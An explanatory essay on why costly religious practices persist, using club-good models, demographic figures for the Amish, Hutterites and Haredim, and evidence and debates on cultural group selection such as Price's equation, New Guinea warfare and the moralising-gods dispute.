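Orthodox Jews may not work on the Sabbath, even if they are falling behind their competitors, unless a life is in danger. In North America, two Christian groups also follow costly practices: the Amish travel by horse and buggy, and the Hutterites own their farms in common. These practices cost money and cannot be put off. Someone who works through a Sabbath, for example, cannot observe it later. Yet the Amish and the ultra-Orthodox Jews of Israel have grown in number much faster than the people around them.

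Religious communities gain members through births and conversions and lose them when people leave. A costly practice can therefore make a community poorer without shrinking it, as long as members can still raise as many children and the children stay. The practice may even give them a reason to stay.

### Why strict rules can make a congregation better

A congregation offers company, help in illness and a place to bring up children. People can enjoy all of this while contributing little, and if many do, there is less to enjoy. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and stigma*, treats religion as a club good, which members produce together and value more when others take part. He argues that strange and burdensome rules can benefit rational members by keeping out people who would take without giving.

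Suppose a congregation has 50 committed members, who each give it 10 hours a week, and 50 hangers-on, who give nothing. Belonging is worth 2 to everyone for each hour the average member gives. The average is 5 hours, so belonging is worth 10. A committed member could have gained 6 by spending her hours elsewhere, so her net gain is 4, while a hanger-on gains the full 10.

The congregation now bans drinking and dancing and requires plain dress. The burden is 4 for a committed member, because she rarely went dancing, and 24 for a hanger-on. A mild version of the rule, also in the table, halves both burdens.

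| | No rule | Mild rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Committed share of members** | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| **Value of belonging** | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| **Committed member's gain** | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| **Hanger-on's gain** | 10 | 0 | none stay |

Under the strict rule, a hanger-on will not give up 24 to belong, because even a congregation full of committed members is worth only 20 to him. Under the mild rule, some hangers-on leave, but their leaving improves the congregation enough that the rest stay. Committed members then put up with the rule and gain nothing from it.

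Rules can also lead the remaining members to contribute more. When nobody may go dancing on Saturday night, members have fewer alternatives to spending the evening together. If each committed member gives three more hours, belonging is worth another 6 to her. If she would otherwise have valued each hour at 1, she gives up 3, so her net gain rises from 10 to 13.

These practices make good costly signals because they are easy to observe. Anyone can see whether a man drives a buggy, whereas a customer can misjudge whether a trader is honest. In *Why aren’t we all hutterites?*, the anthropologist Richard Sosis builds on William Irons's description of religious behaviour as a "hard-to-fake" sign of commitment. In this example, the answer to his title question is that the rule costs a half-hearted person six times as much as it costs a committed one.

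The strict congregation is better for its members but half its former size. It will grow only if this improvement attracts converts or helps it keep more of its children. Makowsky (2010), in *A Theory of Liberal Churches*, points out that the club theory explains the success of strict sects well but leaves a gap on liberal churches. In the example, committed members still gain 4 without any rule, so a lax church might last a long time if they had no stricter one to join.

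### Communes that lasted

Nineteenth-century Americans founded many communes, some religious and some secular, whose members worked for a common stock that shirkers could also draw on. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected the rules and rituals of 83 of them, such as bans on alcohol, meat or private property. The religious communes generally lasted longer than the secular ones. Religious communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer than those that demanded less, but the number of demands made no such difference among secular communes.

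One explanation draws on the anthropologist Roy Rappaport, who thought that ritual ties rules to sacred claims that no experience can refute. If a secular commune bans meat because meat is unhealthy, members can see that their neighbours eat beef and stay healthy, and start to dispute the rule. Members who believe that God forbade meat cannot check that claim, and if they also believe that he watches them, they may keep the rule in private. The club example suggests another reason. A rule helps only if it costs committed members much less than it costs hangers-on, since everyone leaves if it costs them all 24.

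Historians may know of more rules in long-lived communes because those communes left more records. But this bias should have produced the same pattern among secular communes, and it did not. It is harder to rule out that unusually devoted founders both demanded more of members and held their communities together for other reasons.

A community can also last a long time without growing. The Shakers, a Christian sect, lived in communes and were celibate, so they relied on converts and on orphans they brought up. They had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have outlived almost every secular commune of their time, but only a handful remain, in one village in Maine. A celibate community of 4,000 that loses 4 per cent of its members a year to death and departure has to recruit 160 people a year to stay the same size.

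Costly rules can also drive out the people a community most needs. The kibbutzim, Israel's mostly secular communes, traditionally shared income equally, which cost members with valuable skills the most. The economist Ran Abramitzky found that more educated and skilled members were more likely to leave. He also found that after a financial crisis in the late 1980s, richer kibbutzim were more likely to keep equal sharing.

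Common property helps explain this, because members could not take their part of it with them. Suppose an engineer receives an equal share worth 20 and the use of common property worth 10, and could earn 28 elsewhere. He stays, because 30 is more than 28. If debts halve the value of the common property, he has only 25, so he leaves, and everyone else's equal share falls.

### The Amish, the Hutterites and the ultra-Orthodox

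Three communities that have kept costly practices for generations are now large enough to have good population figures. The Young Center for Anabaptist and Pietist Studies' *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) gives the number of Amish in North America, including children. Researchers at the same centre counted the Hutterites from a 2024 directory, and Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies* reports the results.

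Two Israeli institutes disagree about the size and growth of Israel's ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) population. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, give higher figures for both than Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*. Regev and Miletzky identify Haredim in government records with an algorithm that uses, among other things, where people live and study, and they argue that the usual estimates are too high.

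| Community | Members | Growth per year | Children per woman | Children who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amish** | 421,200 (2026) | 2.5% | 5 or more per family | 85% or more |
| **Hutterites** | 58,392 (2024) | 0.4–1.4% since 2009 | 4.8 in 1990 | 98% into the 1970s, lower now |
| **Haredim, Cahaner and Malach** | 1,452,350 (2025) | 4.2% | 6.5 | no figure |
| **Haredim, Regev and Miletzky** | 1.31 million (2025) | 3.45% | 6.2 | 86.5% |

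The range for the Hutterites reflects uncertainty about how many there were in 2009. The Amish had about 5,000 members in 1900, according to The American Interest's *Why Do Godders Have So Many Kids* (2011), so they have grown by an average of 3.5 per cent a year since then.

By comparison, the non-Haredi Jewish population of Israel grows by 1.49 per cent a year. On Regev and Miletzky's figures, the Haredi population therefore grows about 2 percentage points a year faster, enough to double the ratio of Haredi to non-Haredi Jews about every 35 years. Measured by population, the Haredi way of life is a continuing net advantage.

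### How births and retention set the growth rate

A community's growth depends on how many children its members have and on how many of those children stay. Ignoring converts and deaths in childhood:

growth per generation = (children per woman ÷ 2) × share who stay

The yearly growth rate is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the population multiplies each generation, divided by the length of a generation in years. For the Haredim, 6.2 children and a retention rate of 86.5 per cent multiply the population by 2.68 each generation. If a generation lasts 28 years, this is 3.5 per cent a year, close to the rate Regev and Miletzky report. The table gives the yearly growth rate for other combinations.

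| Children per woman | 95% stay | 85% stay | 70% stay | 50% stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **6** | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| **5** | 3.1% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| **4** | 2.3% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| **3** | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.2% | −1.0% |

Births and retention affect a community's growth only through their product. If 85 per cent of children stay, a fall from six births per woman to five reduces growth as much as a fall in retention to 71 per cent.

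The Amish are said to double in number about every 20 years, which would require about 6.2 children per woman if 85 per cent of children stay Amish. Their growth over the past year is closer to what five children per woman would produce, and at that rate their numbers would double in 28 years. One year's estimate is weak evidence, but Religion Watch's *Findings & Footnotes* quotes the demographic researchers Cory Anderson and Rachel Bacon as seeing some evidence of a gradual fall in Amish births.

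Hutterite growth has slowed much more. Until the middle of the twentieth century, Hutterite women averaged more than ten children. If 85 per cent of children now stay, growth since 2009 implies only about three children per woman. Steven Nolt, the Young Center's director, suggests that housing may be one reason. Colonies follow a fairly standard plan with limited space, whereas an Amish family can add a room. The common ownership that holds a colony together may therefore also limit its growth.

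### Whether the growth can last

Some writers expect groups like these to take over. Parents with many children tend to have children who also want many, so over time the largest families should make up more and more of the population and set it growing again. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, show that this does not follow. If no one joins the high-fertility group from outside, it shrinks whenever

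daughters per woman × share who keep the high-fertility pattern < 1

In their example, some people do join the high-fertility type. Women of that type have 1.2 daughters on average, and 80 per cent of those daughters take after their mothers. Women of the low-fertility type have 0.33 daughters on average, and a quarter of those switch to the high type. Fertility runs in families, and high-type women have more than enough daughters to replace themselves, yet the whole population eventually shrinks by about 1.3 per cent per generation.

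The Haredim, whose product is 2.68, are far from meeting this condition. Even if no one joined them, their numbers would keep growing unless births fell below about 2.3 per woman or two-thirds of their children left.

Arenberg and colleagues' other argument is more relevant because it concerns whether high fertility itself lasts. Fertility fell in 46 of the 48 mostly poorer countries they examined, and in all 16 of their groups of Indian women. In the United States, religious women still have more children than others, but family size fell by about 20 per cent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

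Haredi fertility has also declined, from 7.5 births per woman in 2003–2005 to 6.5 in 2021–2023, according to Cahaner and Malach. At that rate it would not reach 2.3 until the late 2090s, but it could fall faster, since the Hutterites' births more than halved within about forty years. Regev and Miletzky link the Haredi decline to the cost of living and to women taking more demanding jobs, so economic pressure does seem to be weakening one of the community's practices. They project 5.1 million Haredim in 2065, or 23 per cent of Israelis, if fertility stays at 6.2, and 3.8 million, or 18 per cent, if it averages 5.

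Galiani and Sosa, in *Composition Beats Collapse*, reach the opposite conclusion from Arenberg and colleagues. In their model, parents choose both how many children to have and how hard to work at passing on their culture. Fitted to American and global data, the model predicts that groups with high fertility and high retention persist, gain share and eventually make the total population grow. The disagreement is mostly about whether today's differences between groups will continue. Galiani and Sosa's world simulation runs for ten generations, nearly 300 years, but the Hutterites' history suggests that a group's fertility can change completely in one or two.

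Members can also stay while the practices become less strict. In 2008, 28 per cent of Haredi adults used the internet, and now 69 per cent do. State-run Haredi primary schools had 1,322 pupils in 2014 and have nearly 24,000 now, though that is only 7.8 per cent of Haredi primary pupils. Population figures count all of these people as Haredim, whether or not their practices have changed.

### When the state pays for the sacrifice

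Many Haredi men study religious texts full-time for years after they marry instead of earning a living. The economist Eli Berman argued in 2000 that this is a costly signal of the kind Iannaccone described, and that state support for the students makes the sacrifice larger.

In the club example, suppose the government pays 10 to anyone who keeps the strict rule. Keeping it now costs a hanger-on 14 instead of 24, which is less than the 20 that belonging is worth to him, so he comes back. To keep him out, the congregation has to make a rule that costs him more than 30 before the subsidy. Subsidising a sacrifice can therefore lead a community to demand more of it, with taxpayers bearing part of the cost.

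Recent figures are consistent with Berman's argument. The number of men in full-time religious study rose by 83 per cent between 2013 and 2023, to 169,366, growing much faster than the population. Cahaner and Malach think increased state support was the likely cause, and that it also stopped the movement of Haredi men into jobs. But full-time study has also been a way to gain exemption from military service, which would attract students even without a subsidy.

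### Wealth, votes and reliance on outsiders

The Haredi population has grown, but Haredim are still poorer than other Jews. Their net income per head is about 4,000 shekels a month, compared with 8,300 for other Jews. On Cahaner and Malach's figures, they make up 18 per cent of Israel's Jewish population, which is counted to include a small number of others, and receive about 10 per cent of that population's income. A third of Haredi families are poor, compared with 14 per cent of other Jewish families. Haredim's total income can still grow quickly because there are more of them every year, but Haredi men's earnings have fallen sharply relative to other men's over the past decade.

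Political power has followed population growth more closely. The two main Haredi parties together won 8.2 per cent of the vote in 1992 and 14.1 per cent in 2022. The Christian groups have not turned their growth into political power, partly because they don't want to. Hutterites refuse to hold political office, and fewer Amish voted in Pennsylvania's Lancaster County in 2024 than in 2020, according to Amish America. The Amish also make up only about 0.1 per cent of the combined population of the United States and Canada.

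All three groups rely on people who do not share their practices. Cahaner and Malach list modern medicine and living standards among the causes of rapid Haredi growth. The Amish also use hospitals, which they could not staff themselves because they leave school at about 14. They sell to outsiders and depend on outsiders' courts, roads and armies.

A host society can withdraw its tolerance. The Hutterites refuse to fight, and many left the United States for Canada because of hostility during the First World War, when the military imprisoned and mistreated conscientious objectors. In 1942, Alberta prohibited land sales to them. Neighbours had complained about their pacifism and about stiff competition from their farms. According to the University of Alberta's *The Hutterian Brethren*, from 1947 they could buy up to 6,400 acres if the site was at least 60 kilometres from an existing colony.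 A colony splits in two when it nears 150 members, and one half has to find new land, so such a law limits how fast the Hutterites can grow.

As such a community grows, its reliance on others burdens them more. Tercatin, in *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*, reports that Haredim are 23.5 per cent of Israelis eligible for military service and may be 40 per cent by 2050. Only 2,560 Haredi men enlisted in 2024. If almost none served, and the army's needs grew in line with the number of eligible people, everyone else would have to serve about 28 per cent longer in 2050 than now. Many Haredim believe that religious study also protects the country, but it does not provide the army with soldiers.

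The same arithmetic applies to public money. Suppose each Haredi received 10 a year more from the state than they paid in. This would cost every other citizen 1.5 a year if Haredim were 13 per cent of the population, 3 at 23 per cent, and 4.7 at 32 per cent, the share in an official projection that Regev and Miletzky reject. As the community grows, it has more votes to defend this support, but other citizens have more reason to vote against it.

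## Comparative evidence on cultural group selection

The Amish and the Haredim have grown mainly by having many children and keeping most of them. A costly norm can also spread because groups that hold it win wars, attract migrants or are imitated by others. Researchers call the general process cultural group selection. It could explain how a value survives even if everyone who honours it falls behind less scrupulous neighbours. Darwin described the idea in *The Descent of Man*, where he argued that a high moral standard gave a man little or no advantage over others in his tribe but gave the tribe an immense advantage over other tribes.

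### How cooperators can lose in every group and gain overall

In the early 1970s, George Price worked out an equation that separates competition within groups from competition between them. Let w be the number of successors a person leaves, whether they are children or imitators, and let h be 1 for someone who holds a norm and 0 for anyone else. W is the average of w in a group, and H is the share of the group that holds the norm. If successors keep the norm they inherit, then

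average w × change in the norm's overall share = Cov(W, H) + average of Cov(w, h) within groups

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. Larger groups count for more in both terms.

Suppose two villages have 100 people each, and cooperators maintain their village's irrigation channels. Each cooperator leaves 0.1 fewer successors as a result. Everyone in the village, including shirkers, gains 0.5 successors multiplied by the share who cooperate. In village A, where 80 per cent cooperate, a cooperator leaves 1.3 successors and a shirker 1.4. In village B, where 20 per cent cooperate, a cooperator leaves 1.0 and a shirker 1.1.

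| | Cooperators | Shirkers | Cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Village A** | 80 → 104 | 20 → 28 | 80% → 78.8% |
| **Village B** | 20 → 20 | 80 → 88 | 20% → 18.5% |
| **Both villages** | 100 → 124 | 100 → 116 | 50% → 51.7% |

The share of cooperators falls in both villages but rises overall, because village A grows faster. The between-group term is 0.036 and the within-group term is −0.016. Their sum is 0.020, and dividing it by the average of 1.2 successors gives the overall rise of 1.7 percentage points.

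In this kind of example, cooperators gain overall when

F_ST > c ÷ b

F_ST is the share of variation that lies between groups, c is what a person loses by cooperating, and b is the total benefit one cooperator produces. In the villages, F_ST is 0.36 and c ÷ b is 0.2. *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* describes altruism of this kind as an extreme test of group structure, because individual and group interests conflict so directly.

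If the villages never mix or split, however, the cooperators' overall share peaks at about 59 per cent after eight generations and then falls towards zero, because shirkers keep spreading inside village A. To last, a norm that puts its followers at a disadvantage within their own group needs something to stop this decline.

Punishment can stabilise cooperation within a group. Once enough villagers fine shirkers, each villager does better by cooperating than by shirking, as in the earlier model of sanctions. One village may then settle on maintaining its channels and another on neglecting them, with neither changing from within. Competition between villages then selects among stable norms without requiring anyone to make a lasting sacrifice. But punishment can stabilise bad norms too. When Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran a cooperation game in 16 societies, players in some of them also punished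 the most generous contributors, and cooperation there stayed low.

### Why norms survive migration better than genes

People who move take their genes with them and pass them on. If the two villages exchange one member in twenty each generation, migration alone halves any genetic difference between them in about 165 years, counting 25 years to a generation. If nine out of ten migrants adopt the customs of their new village, a difference in norms takes about 1,700 years to halve. Newcomers have reason to conform because they risk fines or exclusion otherwise, and children copy what most people around them do.

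In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) measured these differences among herders in northern Kenya by asking 759 people from four ethnic groups about 49 norms. The table compares their results with a genetic study of 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The last column applies the condition above.

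| Groups compared | F_ST | Benefit needed for each unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Congolese ethnic groups, genes** | at most 0.002 | 500 or more |
| **Kenyan clans and territorial sections, norms** | 0.002 to 0.058 | 17 to 500 |
| **Kenyan ethnic groups, norms** | 0.087 to 0.215 | 5 to 11 |

Selection between large groups could hardly spread genes for self-sacrifice, because few good deeds produce a benefit 500 times as large as the helper's loss. A norm with a benefit ten times as large as the loss is easier to imagine, and helping to guard a herd might be one.

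Handley and Mathew then tested whether cooperation follows cultural similarity. They told people 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, and asked what that person should do. When F_ST between the two characters' groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a respondent favoured cooperation fell by nearly half. Norms about raiding predicted cooperation best, which fits the idea that war between groups shaped these norms.

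The study cannot establish that history. Cultural difference and geographic distance were almost perfectly correlated (0.93), so their effects are hard to separate, although raiding norms followed distance less closely. The answers also record what people approve of, not what they do. Respondents were least willing to cooperate in a story about trusting a stranger to sell a cow in town and bring back the money, which is the closest any of the stories comes to the honest trader's market.

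### Clan wars in New Guinea

In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used anthropologists' accounts of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how fast groups replace each other. According to Turchin's summary in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, between 1.6 and 31.3 per cent of clans died out per generation, depending on the ethnic group, with a median of 16.7 per cent. Typically, a clan died out when it lost a war to a neighbour and its members scattered to live with relatives in other clans.

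Soltis and his colleagues calculated that at such rates a norm that helped groups would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups in a region. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose clans with the norm never die out, 16.7 per cent of clans without it die out each generation, and the survivors divide the empty land in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the norm to clans without it then grows by a fifth per generation, so the norm takes 24 generations, or 600 years, to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of clans. If the norm only halves a clan's risk of dying out, it takes about 1,150 years.

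A ratio that grows by a fifth in 25 years corresponds to a growth gap of about 0.7 per cent a year. A norm that slowed a clan's growth by more than that would become less common even if it made the clan unbeatable.

The New Guinea record also contains little information on which norms the winners had, as Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002) concede in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*. It shows that groups disappeared often enough for selection to work, but not that selection favoured cooperation. Their better example comes from southern Sudan, where the Nuer expanded rapidly at the expense of the Dinka in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The anthropologist Raymond Kelly traced this to Nuer customs about marriage payments, which held larger tribes together and so let the Nuer field more fighting men. Many Dinka survived and became Nuer, which would have blurred any genetic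 difference but spread the Nuer customs.

Turchin adds that New Guinea's wars took place mostly between clans of the same ethnic group. The island still has more than a thousand languages, so one people must rarely have replaced another. If clans there differed as little in their norms as the Kenyan clans did, the fiercest competition took place between groups with the least cultural variation for selection to act on.

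### Deaths in early warfare

In a 2009 paper, Samuel Bowles asked whether war was common enough among early hunter-gatherers to have shaped human dispositions. He found that war caused about 14 per cent of deaths on average, both in evidence from ancient skeletons and in records of more recent foragers. His model implied that at this rate, competition between groups could have spread behaviour that was quite harmful to the individual.

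The average is based on a few sites and peoples. Archaeologists have very little direct evidence of war before farming, and they may be more likely to excavate and report a massacre than a peaceful cemetery. Bowles's argument also concerned genes, and Handley and Mathew note that critics thought his earlier estimate of genetic differences between groups was too high. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* points out that theories of this kind assume humans fought their neighbours with unusual intensity, but chimpanzees resemble humans in this respect. If chimpanzees have long fought their neighbours without becoming nearly as cooperative, war alone cannot explain human cooperation.

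### Fairness in small-scale societies

Joseph Henrich and a team of anthropologists ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. If fairness came entirely from a shared human nature, the offers should have varied much less.

In a second round of studies, published in 2010, the team measured each society's reliance on markets by the share of calories its people bought. They also recorded who followed a world religion, such as Islam or Christianity. Market reliance and following a world religion were both associated with larger offers. In the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, the statistical model predicted that someone who bought all their food and followed a world religion would offer about 23 percentage points more than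 someone who bought none and followed a local religion.

Markets and world religions both bring people into regular contact with strangers, so norms of fairness towards strangers may have helped the societies that had them to trade and grow. But the figures cover only one point in time, and the pattern could arise without any group replacing another. Fair-minded people may find it easier to enter markets, and people may learn from trading that fair offers get accepted. Evidence from one Tanzanian village comes closer to showing competition. Brian Paciotti and colleagues found that its Sukuma residents, who belong to an expanding people with an elaborate system of village government, made some of the highest offers anyone had recorded. Their Pimbwe neighbours, who lack such a system, made low offers.

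### The dispute over moralising gods

The psychologist Ara Norenzayan proposed a more specific mechanism, in which belief in a god who watches people and punishes wrongdoing makes them behave well even towards strangers who could never catch them. Societies with such beliefs could therefore cooperate on a larger scale, expand, and spread their religion. If he is right, this is a rare case in which competition rewards honesty that customers can't check.

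Some experiments fit the idea. Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues had 591 people in eight communities privately divide coins between distant strangers of the same religion and either themselves or people near home. Players were supposed to follow the roll of a die, but nobody could see whether they did. People who described their god as more knowing and punishing gave more to the distant strangers. Because the strangers shared the players' faith, the result gives little evidence about honesty towards outsiders.

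Norenzayan's account also implies that moralising gods came before large societies, or at least grew along with them. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues tested this in *Nature* using records of 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years, drawn from Seshat, a database of historical societies. They reported that moralising gods usually appeared after a society had become large and complex. That would make such gods a consequence of growth, though they might still have helped hold large societies together.

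The result depended on how the team handled gaps in the records. In roughly three-fifths of the cases nobody knew whether a society had moralising gods, and the analysis counted these cases as having none, which biases the gods' estimated arrival towards later dates. Suppose a people worshipped a punishing god from the year 500, grew into a kingdom by 800 and began to write in 900. The first evidence of the god dates from 900, so if the analysis counts every earlier century as godless, the god seems to have arrived a century after the kingdom. Bret Beheim and colleagues, among them Norenzayan, showed that the conclusion did not hold when they treated the gaps differently. The journal published their critique in 2021, and the original team retracted the paper.

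Members of the Seshat team have since recoded and reanalysed the data, and they still find that moralising religion did not drive the growth of complex societies. In their later analyses, moralising religion and complex societies both grew mainly out of warfare and the farming and herding that supported it. This conclusion doesn't depend on the old coding, but it comes from largely the same researchers and the same database. Beliefs from before writing also remain hard to recover, a problem for the whole field because the societies whose norms matter most to the theory of cultural group selection often left no record of them. Norenzayan's hypothesis is neither confirmed nor refuted.

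### What the critics dispute

Steven Pinker argued in a 2012 essay that "group selection" adds little to ordinary history. His reasons were that genes copy themselves faithfully and mutate at random, while customs change because people invent, argue and impose, and that a conquering state does not reproduce the way genes do. He also doubted that people evolved to sacrifice themselves for their groups, since rulers have usually had to conscript, pay or threaten their soldiers.

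In *Cultural group selection follows Darwin's classic syllogism for the operation of selection*, Richerson, Baldini and colleagues defended their large 2016 evidence review against such critics. As the title indicates, they think selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in success. The 2002 manuscript by Richerson and colleagues had already allowed for deliberate invention, which their models can include as long as people's foresight is limited. For the survival of costly values, it matters less whether the process is called selection than whether groups with those values gain on others. Pinker's point about soldiers is stronger, because a norm that people follow only under threat does little to keep them honest when nobody is looking.

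The biologist Stuart West and his colleagues object to how the theory's supporters use the word "altruism". *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (Smith 2020) distinguishes two definitions behind the confusion. Theorists of group selection call an act altruistic if it leaves a person worse off than others in her group. Theorists of kin selection, who study how helping relatives spreads, call it altruistic only if it lowers her own lifetime reproduction. In the village of 100, a cooperator gets back only 0.005 of the 0.1 she gives up, so she is an altruist by both definitions. In a group of four she would get back 0.125, which would leave her better off than if she had shirked, though still worse off than any shirker in her group. Cooperation like that in the group of four can spread even when groups form at random, whereas cooperation like that in the village needs cooperators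 to end up together more often than by chance.

Kin selection has its own rule for when helping spreads:

rB > C

B is the benefit to others, C is the cost to the helper, and r measures how much more likely helper and recipient are to share the trait than chance would predict. In large groups r is about the same as F_ST, so the rule gives the same answer for the villages as Price's equation. Smith concludes that the two approaches differ only in perspective, although biologists still argue over cases in which the value of helping depends on what others do. An honest trader who cares about his market share will prefer the group-selection definition, because it compares people with their rivals.

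Smith's own criticism is that it is unclear whether people adopt norms by conformity or punish every breach, as the models assume. People also judge norms and reshape them to suit themselves, and because a person's fortunes often depend on her group's, self-interest can produce norms that benefit everybody. In what looks like an example, Handley and Mathew report that the Rendille endorsed cooperation with the Samburu, a different and militarily stronger people, more often than with another Rendille clan. Handley and Mathew suggest that deliberation among elders may have produced this norm, since the Rendille need the Samburu as friends.

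*Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour* reports large differences in helpfulness between the suburbs of one city. Here too, each suburb may have its own norms, or people may help less where life is harder.

Critics have also questioned the statistics. The 2016 review computed F_ST from opinion surveys and reported values consistently above 0.01 and sometimes above 0.6, but *Human evolutionary history and contemporary evolutionary theory provide insight* (2016) says that the review misapplied the measure. One reason for caution is that the condition F_ST > c ÷ b applies to the costly behaviour itself, and two nations that differ greatly in their views on immigration may hardly differ in how often their people return a lost wallet.

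### Outsiders, slow spread and few rivals

Selection between groups, the between-group term in Price's equation, favours whatever makes a group succeed, including cruelty to its enemies. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd described this among the Turkana, one of the four peoples in the Kenyan study. Raids between ethnic groups accounted for half of deaths among Turkana men, and killings by other Turkana for 1 per cent. The average raiding party had 315 men, most of them not close relatives, and men who showed cowardice risked a beating from their peers. Turkana raiders strongly approved of stealing cattle from another people and condemned stealing from another Turkana territory, although their own community would have gained in both cases.

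So the process can protect the widow who never reads her contract if she belongs to the trader's group, but it gives the tourist little protection and may even favour the trader who cheats him. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* found that people favoured their compatriots to a similar degree across the countries studied. Groups can grow, and a world religion may extend honesty to a billion fellow believers, but some people are still outside it.

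Cultural group selection protects a value only if the value helps the group succeed. Rest days and handwork can survive if they bind a community together, as demands for sacrifice seem to have done in religious communes. Otherwise competition between groups erodes them, as it did when farming societies displaced foragers who were better fed.

Spreading by conquest is also slow. If a norm puts its holders at a disadvantage of 0.5 per cent a year, their ratio to rivals halves in 139 years, long before a helpful norm could spread across a region at the rates seen in New Guinea. Copying and migration can work much faster. In the nineteenth century German dye firms hired university chemists and set up research laboratories, and by 1900 they dominated a world market that British firms had opened. British and American firms copied the German system on a large scale after the Second World War. In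 an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, most players at first chose a group without punishment, but by the end almost all had moved to the one that fined shirkers. However, people copy and join what visibly works, and outsiders may find a rival's moral constraints harder to see than its laboratories.

Finally, the process needs many groups. Suppose half of them have a helpful norm, each group without it is 20 per cent more likely to be the next to collapse, and a copy of a randomly chosen group replaces each one that collapses. With 40 groups, the norm has a 97 per cent chance of taking over. With four, its chance is 59 per cent, not much better than a coin toss. A single world government would have no rivals, so its norms would depend entirely on what happened inside it.
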